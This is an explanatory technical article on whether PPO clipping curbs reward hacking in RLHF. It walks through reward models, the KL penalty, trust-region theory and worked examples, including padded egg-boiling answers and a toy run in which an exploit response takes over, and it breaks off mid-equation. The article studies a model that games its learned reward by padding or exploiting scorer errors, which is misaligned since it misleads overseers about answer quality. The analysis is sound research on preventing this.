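# Does PPO clipping prevent reward hacking when the reward is learned and the distribution shifts?

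## What the question asks, and the training loop behind it

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the kind of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that led to higher rewards. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games, where the simulator or the game supplies the reward. PPO later became a standard way to train chat models. Chat has no built-in score, so developers train a second neural network on human data and use its output as the reward. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

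Clipping, a central part of PPO, removes the gain from changing the model's behaviour by more than a set amount on one batch of data. Schulman and colleagues wanted to take several training steps on the same batch, but had found that doing so without a limit often led to "destructively large policy updates". Reward hacking is a different problem, in which training raises the model's score without improving its answers, or while making them worse. Discouraging large changes might help with both. The question is whether clipping helps with reward hacking when the reward comes from a network trained on human data and the model is given data unlike those it trained on.

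### From human data to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, divides the standard pipeline into three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers take a language model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with answers that people wrote, so that it learns to imitate those answers. Good demonstrations are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is often no single correct answer. People find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write one.

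The next stage uses such comparisons to fit a reward model, a network trained on human data to score responses. Developers usually build it from a language model by removing the output layer and adding one that gives a single number. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the usual assumption (the Bradley–Terry model) is that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}.$$

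Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities.

Suppose a user asks a chat model, "How long should I boil an egg?" One answer gives the time in two sentences. Another gives the same time, then adds three paragraphs about altitude, egg sizes and the history of the egg timer. If the reward model scores the short answer 1.0 and the long one 2.2, the formula converts the difference of 1.2 into a 77 per cent chance that a person prefers the long answer. These numbers are invented, but the bias towards long answers is real. *ODIN* (2024), from NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, describes verbosity as the most common pattern of reward hacking in practice and attributes it largely to human raters' preference for longer responses.

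### One turn of the loop

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model being trained is now called the policy. It is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt or, seen step by step, over the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the prompt and the text so far. According to *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024), PPO typically loads up to four models at once: the policy, the reward model, a critic and a frozen reference copy. Each iteration of the loop runs as follows.

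1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the software records the probability it gave to each token.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer. Its score arrives at the last token only; the tokens before that earn nothing from it.
3. The critic, a network that predicts the reward still to come from a given point in the text, supplies a baseline. The advantage measures how much better a sampled response or token did than expected. If the critic predicted 1.6 at the start of both egg answers, the simplest estimate (score minus prediction) gives the long answer an advantage of +0.6 and the short one −0.6.
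4. An optimiser changes the policy's weights so that tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less so. Clipping acts at this step. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, gives one to four such gradient steps per batch as common practice.
5. The updated policy takes over the writing of answers, and the loop starts again with a new batch.

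The long answer scored higher than predicted, so its tokens become more probable, and later batches will tend to contain more answers like it. None of the five steps checks whether the extra paragraphs helped anyone boil an egg. Lambert says a run often has thousands or millions of batches.

Some newer methods drop the critic. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clipping, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average.

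### Three policies and two comparisons

This loop uses three versions of the same network. They are identical at the start of training, which may be one reason people mix them up.

| Policy | What it is | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | The model in training | At every gradient step |
| Old policy | The recent copy that wrote the current batch | After every batch |
| Reference policy | A fixed copy from before reinforcement learning, usually the supervised fine-tuned model | Never |

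Clipping compares the current policy with the old policy. For each sampled token it looks at the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{current}}(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far})},$$

which equals 1 at the first gradient step on a batch and moves away from 1 as the steps accumulate.

The KL penalty compares the current policy with the reference policy. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are equal. To estimate it, the software takes answers that the policy wrote and averages the logarithm of the probability the policy gave them over the probability the reference gives them. RLHF systems commonly subtract this quantity, answer by answer, from the reward model's score:

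$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{current}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference.

A single token shows how different the two comparisons can be. Suppose that, after the boiling time, the reference policy went on with the word "Historically" 2 per cent of the time, that the old policy does so 10 per cent of the time, and that the current policy has reached 11 per cent. The ratio is 1.1. With a clipping range of $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the best-scoring value in the robot experiments of Schulman and colleagues, clipping leaves this token alone, because 1.1 lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Against the reference policy the probability has grown by a factor of 5.5. The logarithm of 5.5 is about 1.7, so with $\beta = 0.05$ the penalty takes about 0.085 off the reward for this token. (A table of settings in *The Hitchhiker's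 Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the typical range for the coefficient.)

The terms "trust region" and "KL penalty" add to the confusion because each is used for distance from two different policies. A trust region is a set of policies close to the old policy, within which an update should stay. PPO inherited the idea from Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which strictly limits the average KL divergence between the old policy and the updated one. Clipping approximates that limit with less computation. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls the KL term "the trust region of RLHF", although that term measures distance from the reference policy. Schulman and colleagues also tested a KL penalty as an alternative to clipping, but theirs measured distance from the old policy. In work on RLHF, an unqualified "KL penalty" means the penalty for distance from the reference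 policy.

### Four operations called clipping

RLHF software may clip several quantities, and papers do not always specify which one. Ratio clipping, the PPO rule, removes the gain from pushing the ratio above $1 + \varepsilon$ when the advantage is positive, or below $1 - \varepsilon$ when it is negative. Reward clipping restricts the reward model's score to a fixed interval, $[-c, c]$ in the version *ODIN* tests, before the score is used to compute the advantage. Value-loss clipping, an optional line in Lambert's example code, limits how much the critic can reduce its loss by moving its predictions far from those it made when the policy generated the batch. Gradient clipping caps the size of the gradient, either to keep training stable or, as in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026), to limit how much any one training example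 can influence the model.

The question about reward hacking concerns ratio clipping, which is different from reward clipping. Reward clipping acts directly on the score a hacked answer receives, whereas ratio clipping leaves that score unchanged and only restrains how much one batch can change the policy in response.

### Reward hacking, and two kinds of shift

The reward model's score is a proxy reward, the number that training raises. The true reward is the quality the designers want, which in the example is a useful answer about eggs. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while the true reward stays the same or falls. It happens, for example, if the chat model's average score rises from 1.0 to 2.2 because its answers are three paragraphs longer but no more useful to readers.

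Reward hacking is measured as over-optimisation, where past some point in training the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Many papers use the two terms interchangeably. To measure over-optimisation, researchers need a stand-in for the true reward. A common design uses a stronger "gold" reward model to label the training data for a proxy reward model, trains the policy against the proxy, and grades the policy's answers with the gold model. *ODIN* instead compares the quality of answers at equal length, as rated by an outside evaluator.

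Hacking is possible because the reward model was trained on only a limited sample of answers, which in the standard pipeline often come from the supervised fine-tuned model. As the policy changes, so do the answers the reward model has to score. This is policy-induced shift, and it happens even if the prompts stay the same. Lambert describes a case that fits the running example. Systems usually cap the length of an answer, and when a policy keeps reaching the cap, the reward model receives answers cut off before the end. Its training data contained few such answers, so its scores become unpredictable.

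Evaluation shift is a difference in prompts, tasks or environment between training and evaluation. For example, the chat model might be trained on cooking questions and then evaluated on tax law. Something outside the training loop causes this shift, whatever the loop's settings.

In the pipeline that Liu and colleagues describe, demonstrations train the policy and comparisons train the reward model. A demonstration-trained reward model instead learns from examples of human behaviour, without any comparisons between responses. For the egg question, it would have answers that people wrote, but no record of anyone preferring one answer to another. If the writers tended to give long answers, the network could learn to treat length as a mark of quality from these data too.

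### Four claims in one question

The question of whether PPO clipping prevents reward hacking when the reward is learned and the data distribution shifts combines four claims that need different evidence.

- **Clipping prevents reward hacking at all.** This could be true or false even with a reward that someone wrote by hand, such as a game score with a loophole in it. Anyone who asks whether clipping *still* protects a model under harder conditions has already granted it. The direct test is to train the same model with and without clipping, or with several values of $\varepsilon$, and compare the true reward.
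- **Clipping prevents it when the reward is learned.** A reward model has errors that nobody wrote down and nobody can list in advance, and their size may depend on how far the policy has moved.
- **Clipping prevents it when the reward comes from demonstrations.** Evidence from reward models trained on comparisons carries over only if the two kinds of model go wrong in similar ways.
- **Clipping prevents it under shift.** Policy-induced shift and evaluation shift need separate answers, because a safeguard might cope with the one and be useless against the other.

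Published views differ on whether clipping helps. *ODIN* credits it with reducing hacking on length. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected the loss less than 5 per cent of the time on average in their RLHF runs. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, list reward hacking among the problems clipping causes. The table of settings in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* links too wide a clipping range only to instability, and links reward hacking to a KL coefficient that is too low. Both *ODIN* and *Back to Basics* used reward models trained on comparisons, so neither result applies directly to a reward learned from demonstrations.

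## What clipping does in a single update

PPO's clipping approximates TRPO's trust region, which is based on a theorem about what limiting the distance between two policies guarantees. The guarantee covers only the reward used in training, which matters a great deal when that reward comes from a reward model.

### The guarantee behind the trust region

The data in a batch come from the old policy, while the optimiser has to choose a new one. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, judged candidate policies by a surrogate, a substitute for real performance that needs only the old policy's data:

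$$L(\pi) = \eta(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \sum_s d_{\text{old}}(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, A(s, a).$$

Here $\eta(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$. The term $d_{\text{old}}(s)$ is how often the old policy reaches state $s$, with the same discount, and $A(s, a)$ is the advantage of action $a$ in that state. For a chat model, a state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token. The surrogate tracks real performance when the policy changes very little. It becomes less accurate as the change grows, because the new policy reaches different partial texts, while the surrogate still weights states by how often the old policy reached them.

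The theorem limits that error:

$$\eta(\pi) \ge L(\pi) - C \max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage in absolute size. At the old policy the KL term is zero and the two sides are equal. Any policy that raises the right-hand side must therefore have a higher $\eta$ than the old policy, and an algorithm that repeats this step never loses ground.

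However, the constant $C$ is very large. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $A_{\max} = 1$, it is 39,600, so a KL divergence of only 0.01 subtracts 396 from the bound. No update in this example could lose more than 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so at this distance the theorem doesn't rule out any possible loss. In the TRPO paper, Schulman and colleagues noted that the theoretical coefficient would allow only very small steps. They replaced the penalty with a hard limit, $\delta$, on the KL divergence, and set it to 0.01. They also replaced the maximum over all states, which is impractical to enforce, with an average. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved a bound on the worst-case performance loss for this average form, which depends on $\delta$.

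The proof assumes exact advantages, and Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that their theory "ignores estimation error for the advantage function". RLHF adds another gap, because $\eta$ is then the expected score from the reward model. Suppose the reward model overrates long answers about boiling eggs. Even with exact advantages, the theorem guarantees only that the expected score will not fall from one update to the next. The answers can become less useful while the score rises, for example if the policy adds a little more padding with each update. Reward hacking is therefore possible even with an exact trust region, which clipping only approximates.

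### The clipped objective, case by case

PPO keeps the product of ratio and advantage from TRPO's surrogate and drops the KL limit. With $\rho_t$ for the ratio and $A_t$ for the advantage of sampled token $t$, the objective of Schulman and colleagues in the PPO paper is

$$L^{\text{CLIP}} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \bar\rho_t A_t\big)\big].$$

Here $\bar\rho_t$ is the clipped ratio. It equals $\rho_t$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and outside that range it equals the nearer limit. Training follows the gradient of this average upward, so a token affects the update only if its term has a nonzero slope at the current ratio. The table shows the possible cases with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and the two advantages from the egg example, +0.6 for the long answer and −0.6 for the short one.

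| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller of the two | Push on the token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6 | 1.1 (inside) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | Up |
| +0.6 | 1.5 (above) | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 | None |
| +0.6 | 0.7 (below) | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.42 | Up |
| −0.6 | 0.9 (inside) | −0.54 | −0.54 | −0.54 | Down |
| −0.6 | 0.5 (below) | −0.30 | −0.48 | −0.48 | None |
| −0.6 | 1.4 (above) | −0.84 | −0.72 | −0.84 | Down |

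A token's gradient disappears only when its probability has already moved more than 20 per cent in the direction the advantage favours. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the minimum in PPO's objective preserves the gradient so that training can correct the mistake. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried PPO without the minimum on simulated robots, and it failed on every task.

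The table applies whether or not the advantage is correct. Suppose a padded answer should have a negative advantage, but an error in the reward model makes it +0.6. The objective then raises the probability of the padding until the ratio reaches 1.2. Beyond that point, clipping means the objective gives no further benefit for raising it on that batch, just as it would for a good answer.

In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues describe the clipped objective as a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate, not on real performance. TRPO's theorem does bound real performance, but PPO loses that guarantee when it drops the KL term, as the survey *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) points out. PPO therefore does not guarantee that even the reward model's score will rise.

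### Why clipping does nothing on fresh data

At the first gradient step on a batch, every ratio is 1, so every token lies inside the clipping range and the clipped and unclipped objectives have the same gradient. A system that takes only one gradient step per batch before collecting new answers is in effect training without clipping, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$.

Clipping can begin to act at the second step. Developers often split a batch into smaller groups of answers and take one step on each group. The step on the first group changes the weights, so the ratios have already started to move when the optimiser reaches the second group, even though it has not yet used those answers. The ratios can drift further with more groups, more passes over the same batch or a higher learning rate. The few gradient steps per batch that are common in RLHF limit this drift, which is consistent with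 Ahmadian and colleagues' finding that clipping seldom affected the loss.

Large language models can be an exception because many systems use one program to write answers quickly and another to compute gradients. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that, on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. The ratio between these probabilities varies most for rare tokens. If the software takes the old probability from the program that wrote the answers, some ratios differ from 1 before any training step, and clipping may respond to a numerical mismatch instead of a change in the policy.

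### Why clipping is not a constraint

Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's ratio further outside the clip range, but it doesn't limit how far the ratio can move. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) also describes clipping as removing an incentive. Once the ratio of a token with a positive advantage passes 1.2, its term in the objective is constant. In the egg example, ratios of 1.5 and 3 both give 0.72, so the term doesn't push the ratio further up or back down.

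Clipping also does not shorten the step that takes a token's ratio past the clip limit. With a limit of 1.2, a token at ratio 1.19 still has its full gradient, and how far the next step moves it depends on the learning rate. TRPO, by contrast, enforces its constraint at every update.

A token can also keep moving after its own gradient has vanished, because all tokens share the same network weights. Suppose that "Historically" has reached a ratio of 1.3 and clipping has switched off its term. The other tokens in the padded paragraphs may still lie inside the range, and the changes that make them more probable can make "Historically" more probable too. Wang and colleagues proved that this happens, for a small enough step, whenever

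$$\langle \nabla L^{\text{CLIP}}, \nabla \rho_t \rangle\, A_t > 0,$$

that is, whenever the combined gradient of the batch points in a direction that carries the clipped ratio further out. They checked the condition on over a million samples from their benchmark tasks. It held in 25 to 45 per cent of cases, depending on the task. Optimisers with momentum, which carry part of earlier gradients into the current step, can have the same effect.

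Clipping also applies only to tokens that the old policy sampled. For example, the old policy might give three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and sample the first. An update could then change the probabilities to 0.5, 0.499999 and 0.000001. The sampled token's ratio is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect. Yet the KL divergence from the old policy is about 2.3, or 230 times TRPO's limit of 0.01, and it grows without bound as the third probability approaches zero. Wang and colleagues proved more generally that keeping the sampled ratio within the clipping range places no upper limit on the KL divergence.

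*You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (Sun, Kurin and colleagues, 2022) offers a partial reply. TRPO's theorem was first stated in terms of total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability and can never exceed 1. In the example above it is 0.2. If every ratio stayed between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, total variation would stay below $\varepsilon$ and a trust region would hold after all. The condition covers every action, including those the policy did not sample, so this guarantee depends on how far the ratios move from 1 in practice.

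### How far the ratios strayed on control tasks

The main measurements date from 2019 to 2022 and come from simulated robots, where networks much smaller than a language model choose continuous movements. Wang and colleagues ran PPO with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and recorded the probability ratios at the end of each round of updates. On three tasks (Hopper, Reacher and Walker2d), more than 30 per cent of the ratios lay outside the clipping range. The largest ratio exceeded 4 on every task, against a nominal ceiling of 1.2, but the maximum reflects only the most extreme sample, so the 30 per cent figure is more informative.

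Sun and colleagues found a wider spread of ratios on Ant, a four-legged robot. At the best-performing clipping range, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ratios ranged from about 0.007 to 4.48, even though the learning rate fell steadily during training. Their bound on total variation becomes trivial once ratios leave the interval from 0.5 to 2. The ratios also grew with more passes over each batch, even when $\varepsilon$ and the learning-rate schedule stayed the same. The clipping range was therefore only one of several things that determined how far the policy moved.

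They then replaced clipping with a stopping rule. After each pass over the batch, their algorithm computes the average of $|\rho - 1|$ and collects new data once the average passes a threshold, 0.25 in most experiments. The algorithm outperformed clipped PPO by a large margin on four of the harder robots. Adding a KL-based stopping rule to ordinary PPO also helped on several tasks and kept the ratios within bounds.

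Researchers also disagree about how much of PPO's success is due to clipping. Sun and colleagues cite *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) among the studies that credit details of the code instead. Wang and colleagues discuss a 2018 study by Ilyas and colleagues that reduced PPO to its clipped objective. Without extras such as reward scaling and value-loss clipping, this version neither restrained the policy nor learned. Clipping was evidently not sufficient in that experiment, though it might still be necessary.

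### Rare and common tokens

A language model chooses from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more, most of them very improbable at any point. Clipping applies the same limits to the probability ratio whether a token is rare or common, which is a difficulty that mostly doesn't arise with robots. The next table shows four changes in token probability with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, assuming the advantage favours the change. The last two examples come from Qi and colleagues.

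| Change in the token's probability | Ratio | Probability moved | Does clipping act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.001 | Yes |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 1.19 | 0.15 | No |
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | Yes |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | No |

Qi and colleagues attribute the problem to sampling. Total variation at a given point in the text is half the average of $|\rho - 1|$ over tokens drawn from the old policy. A token of probability 0.001 has very little weight in this average because the policy draws it only once in a thousand times. Clipping instead applies its threshold to each sampled token separately, in effect estimating an average over the whole vocabulary from a single draw.

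Clipping limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so a token with a lower old probability has less room to change. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token at 0.08, which can rise by only 0.016 before clipping acts, although it is 0.92 short of certainty. The upper limit of 1.2 has no effect on a token that starts above about 0.83, because its ratio could not reach 1.2 even if the token became certain.

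When Qi and colleagues removed the clipping limits for tokens with an old probability below 0.1 while training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics, training became considerably more efficient. In the ordinary run, most clipped tokens had probabilities below 0.15.

If these results carry over to reward hacking, which the experiments did not test, clipping would slow the spread of a phrase that the policy seldom uses, such as a new kind of padding, but it would slow a new and better way of answering just as much. Once a padding phrase is the most likely continuation, clipping would barely slow its rise to near certainty.

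Limiting each token's ratio also does little to limit how much the probability of a whole answer can change. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the ratios multiply. If each of 100 tokens reaches a ratio of 1.2, the answer becomes $1.2^{100}$, or about 83 million, times more probable, and no token has left the clipping range. If all 100 ratios fall to 0.8, the answer becomes about 4.9 billion times less probable. Real updates are usually much smaller. An average ratio of 1.01 multiplies the answer's probability by only 2.7. But the tokens of an answer tend to move in the same direction, because methods such as GRPO give all of them the same advantage.

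Qi and colleagues also derived a version of the TRPO bound for answers of finite length. If an answer has at most $T$ tokens and the reward never exceeds $\xi$ in absolute size, the bound subtracts

$$2\,\xi\, T(T-1)\, D_{\max}^2$$

from the surrogate's estimate of the improvement, where $D_{\max}$ is the largest total variation at any point in the text. With $\xi = 1$, $T = 100$ and $D_{\max} = 0.01$, the subtraction is 1.98. Rewards between −1 and 1 cannot fall by more than 2, so the guarantee is almost empty. An answer of 1,000 tokens would need a $D_{\max}$ of about 0.001 to do equally well. As in the original theorem, the reward in question is whatever the system trains on.

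### Replacing the ratio test

Recent methods try to restore the trust region that clipping approximates. Li and colleagues keep the clip but compute a separate range for every token. Their method, BandPO, starts from a limit $\delta$ on a chosen divergence between the old and new distributions and finds the smallest and largest ratio a token can have within it. The calculation is manageable because, at these extremes, all the other tokens grow or shrink by the same factor. If total variation is the chosen divergence, the condition for a token of old probability $p$ reduces to

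$$p\,|\rho - 1| \le \delta.$$

Every token's probability can then change by the same amount. With $\delta = 0.1$, a token at 0.001 can rise to 0.101 and a token at 0.80 can rise to 0.90. On mathematics benchmarks with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, BandPO did better than both standard clipping and Clip-Higher, a common adjustment that raises only the upper limit.

Qi and colleagues' Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) applies a similar test without recomputing a range. It removes a token's gradient when the policy is moving away from the old one and the estimated divergence exceeds a threshold. Storing the full distribution for every token would take too much memory, so the simplest version compares only the sampled token's old and new probabilities. A fuller version that also tracks the 20 most probable tokens performed about the same.

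Both methods still work by switching gradients off. Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, go further and move the distribution itself. If the new distribution for a token lies outside a KL limit around the old one, TROLL replaces it in the training objective with the nearest distribution inside:

$$\pi_{\text{projected}} \propto \exp\left(\frac{\lambda \log \pi_{\text{old}} + \log \pi_{\text{current}}}{\lambda + 1}\right).$$

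With $\lambda = 0$ the distribution is unchanged, and a larger $\lambda$ pulls it towards the old policy. Gradients pass through the projection, so tokens at the boundary still contribute to learning. Very few tokens need to be projected. The network's output before projection can still lie outside the limit, so TROLL adds a penalty that pulls it towards the projected version. TROLL raised success rates over clipping by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points in mathematics training and by 7 to 18 in code generation.

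These are improvements in training, with rewards that mostly come from checking whether an answer is correct. Becker and colleagues state that TROLL, like clipping, does not tie the policy to a fixed reference. The policy can therefore still move far from its starting point over a long run.

### The case that clipping still restrains updates

Clipping is still useful. Wang and colleagues, who proved that it does not guarantee that probability ratios stay within the clipping range or that the policy stays within a trust region, also tested PPO with $\varepsilon$ raised to 0.6 and with no clipping. In both variants, the ratios and KL divergences became much larger, and both failed on all the tasks, with scores that fluctuated sharply during training. Across their methods, performance generally improved as the restraint on the policy became stronger.

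The PPO paper reports a similar contrast on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Without clipping or any penalty, the average score was −0.39, largely because one robot ended up far worse than random. Clipping at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gave averages of 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70, and the best KL penalty gave 0.74. In the first update on one task, the clipped objective peaked at a KL divergence of about 0.02 from the old policy, twice the limit in TRPO's experiments.

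Work on language models supports the need for limiting policy updates. Qi and colleagues trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a stable method should approach perfect accuracy. Training without a trust region eventually collapsed, even with a tiny learning rate. To find the cause, they took a method without a trust region and blocked only the updates that cut a sampled token's probability by 0.5 or more after a negative advantage. Blocking these updates, which made up at most 0.5 per cent of the total, was enough to keep training stable. Sun and colleagues replace clipping with a stopping rule, but that rule still limits the same probability ratios.

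All of this evidence concerns stability. The robot experiments took their reward from the simulator and the mathematics experiments from checking answers, so a higher score meant better performance on the task as the researchers had defined it. Qi and colleagues also compared DPPO with GRPO in two RLHF runs, where the reward came from a model trained on human preferences. DPPO's more accurate trust region raised the reward model's score faster and to a higher final level. A Qwen3 model trained with DPPO also won 80.9 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, an outside benchmark, after a correction for length, so the gain probably didn't come only from longer answers. But if a reward model does have exploitable errors, a method that raises its score more efficiently may well reach them sooner.

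## Why limiting each update does not limit the whole run

Assume for now that clipping strictly enforces its limit, and that the limit applies to the probability of a whole response, which is much stricter than PPO's limit on each token. Each update can then multiply a response's probability by no less than 0.8 and no more than 1.2. But PPO replaces the old policy after every batch, so each update's limit is measured from the policy the previous update produced. A response with probability 0.001 can reach 0.0012 after one update and 0.00144 after two. After 35 updates it can be above one half, because $0.001 \times 1.2^{35}$ is about 0.59.

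A narrower clipping range only raises the number of updates needed for a given increase in probability. Growth by a factor of $G$ takes at least $\ln G / \ln(1+\varepsilon)$ updates, so a one-in-a-thousand response needs 66 updates to pass a probability of one half with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and 625 with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The count grows only logarithmically as the starting probability falls. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a one-in-a-million response needs 72 updates, about twice as many as a one-in-a-thousand response. These counts all fit easily within Lambert's figure of thousands or millions of batches per run.

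This arithmetic shows only what the limit allows. Where the policy actually goes depends on the reward.

### What many small steps add up to

One version of the update has an exact solution. Suppose that at each step the new policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \frac{1}{s}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}}),$$

which is the expected score from the reward model minus a penalty for leaving the old policy. A small $s$ means a heavy penalty and therefore a small step. Rearranging the terms turns this objective into

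$$\frac{1}{s}\Big[\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)\Big], \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{s\, r(y)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to 1. The KL term is smallest when the two distributions are equal, so the best new policy is $\pi^*$. Each step multiplies every response's probability by $e^{s\,r(y)}$ and then rescales.

Repeating the step adds up the exponents. After $K$ steps from a starting policy $\pi_0$,

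$$\pi_K(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{K s\, r(y)}.$$

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves both formulas for a model that answers prompts and receives one reward per response.

The same algebra also solves the standard RLHF problem, in which the penalty has weight $\beta$ and measures distance from a fixed reference policy. Its optimum is

$$\pi_\beta(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

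If the reference is the starting policy, the two results are identical when $\beta = 1/(Ks)$. A run of $K$ small steps therefore produces the same policy as a single optimization with a KL penalty to the starting policy, and taking ten times as many steps reduces that penalty to a tenth. As $K$ goes to infinity, the penalty vanishes, and only the responses with the highest proxy reward keep any probability.

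The formula describes what happens to a policy that improves steadily under a perfect limit on each update. Its derivation assumes that every response has its own freely adjustable probability, that the expected rewards are exact, and that each step reaches its optimum. PPO meets none of these conditions and does not carry out this calculation.

### A run in which every step is small

Suppose a model can give three responses to a prompt: a plain one, a good one, and an exploit that the reward model badly overrates. Their starting probabilities are 0.70, 0.299 and 0.001. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3, while their true rewards are 0, 1 and −5. With $s = 0.05$, the formula gives the following run.

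| Steps | Equivalent $\beta$ | Plain | Good | Exploit | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.700 | 0.299 | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.457 | 0.530 | 0.013 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| 23 | 0.87 | 0.418 | 0.563 | 0.019 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.211 | 0.667 | 0.122 | 1.03 | 0.06 |
| 60 | 0.33 | 0.047 | 0.406 | 0.547 | 2.05 | −2.33 |
| 100 | 0.20 | <0.001 | 0.013 | 0.986 | 2.97 | −4.92 |

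Each step looks safe on its own. The scores differ by at most 3, so every ratio lies between $e^{-0.15}$ and $e^{0.15}$ (0.86 to 1.16), and clipping with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ would never take effect. The KL divergence between successive policies stays below about 0.0015, well under TRPO's limit of 0.01. The proxy reward rises at every step, as the trust-region theorem guarantees.

The true reward rises for the first 23 steps, and that improvement is real. Its rate of change is the covariance between true and proxy reward across the policy's current responses:

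$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[\text{true}]}{d(Ks)} = \mathrm{Cov}(\text{true}, \text{proxy}).$$

At first, nearly all high-scoring responses are good, so the covariance is positive. As the exploit becomes more common, it accounts for more of the high scores, and the covariance turns negative at about step 23. The reward model has not changed, but its errors matter more because the policy triggers them more often.

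With $s = 0.005$, the policy would pass through the same points in ten times as many steps, and the true reward would again peak at 0.47. Making the exploit rarer at the start only delays the outcome. The exploit overtakes the good response at step 58 if its initial probability is one in a thousand, and at step 127 if it is one in a million.

A hard limit on the ratios could work better than the KL penalty because it stops the exploit's higher score from making it grow faster. Suppose each update picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward among those whose ratios all lie between 0.8 and 1.2. At first, the good response and the exploit both become 20 per cent more likely with each update, and the good response becomes dominant long before the exploit is common. The true reward reaches 0.88 after 13 updates, nearly twice the earlier peak. But the exploit keeps growing at the same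 rate, displacing the good response. The true reward is negative after 29 updates and about −2.5 after 35.

### Clipping and the direction of training

Theoretical work on PPO's own clipping rule supports the same conclusion. In *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality*, Huang, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) proved that a version of clipped PPO converges to the best policy for the reward it receives. Their simplest theorem assumes a table of probabilities in place of a network, exact advantages, and unlimited visits to every action in every state. For a variant with two-layer neural networks, they also showed that the clipping range changes the rate of convergence only by a constant factor. As in TRPO's theorem, the reward is the one used in training, so if the reward model is flawed, the best policy is the one that gains the most reward by exploiting the flaw.

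When updates are small, clipping may have no effect at all. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with a checker that wrongly accepts some bad answers and wrongly rejects some good ones. They tracked $p$, the total probability of bad answers to a prompt, and found that for small steps it follows

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\, \frac{J}{\sigma}\, [p(1-p)]^2\, C + O(\eta^2).$$

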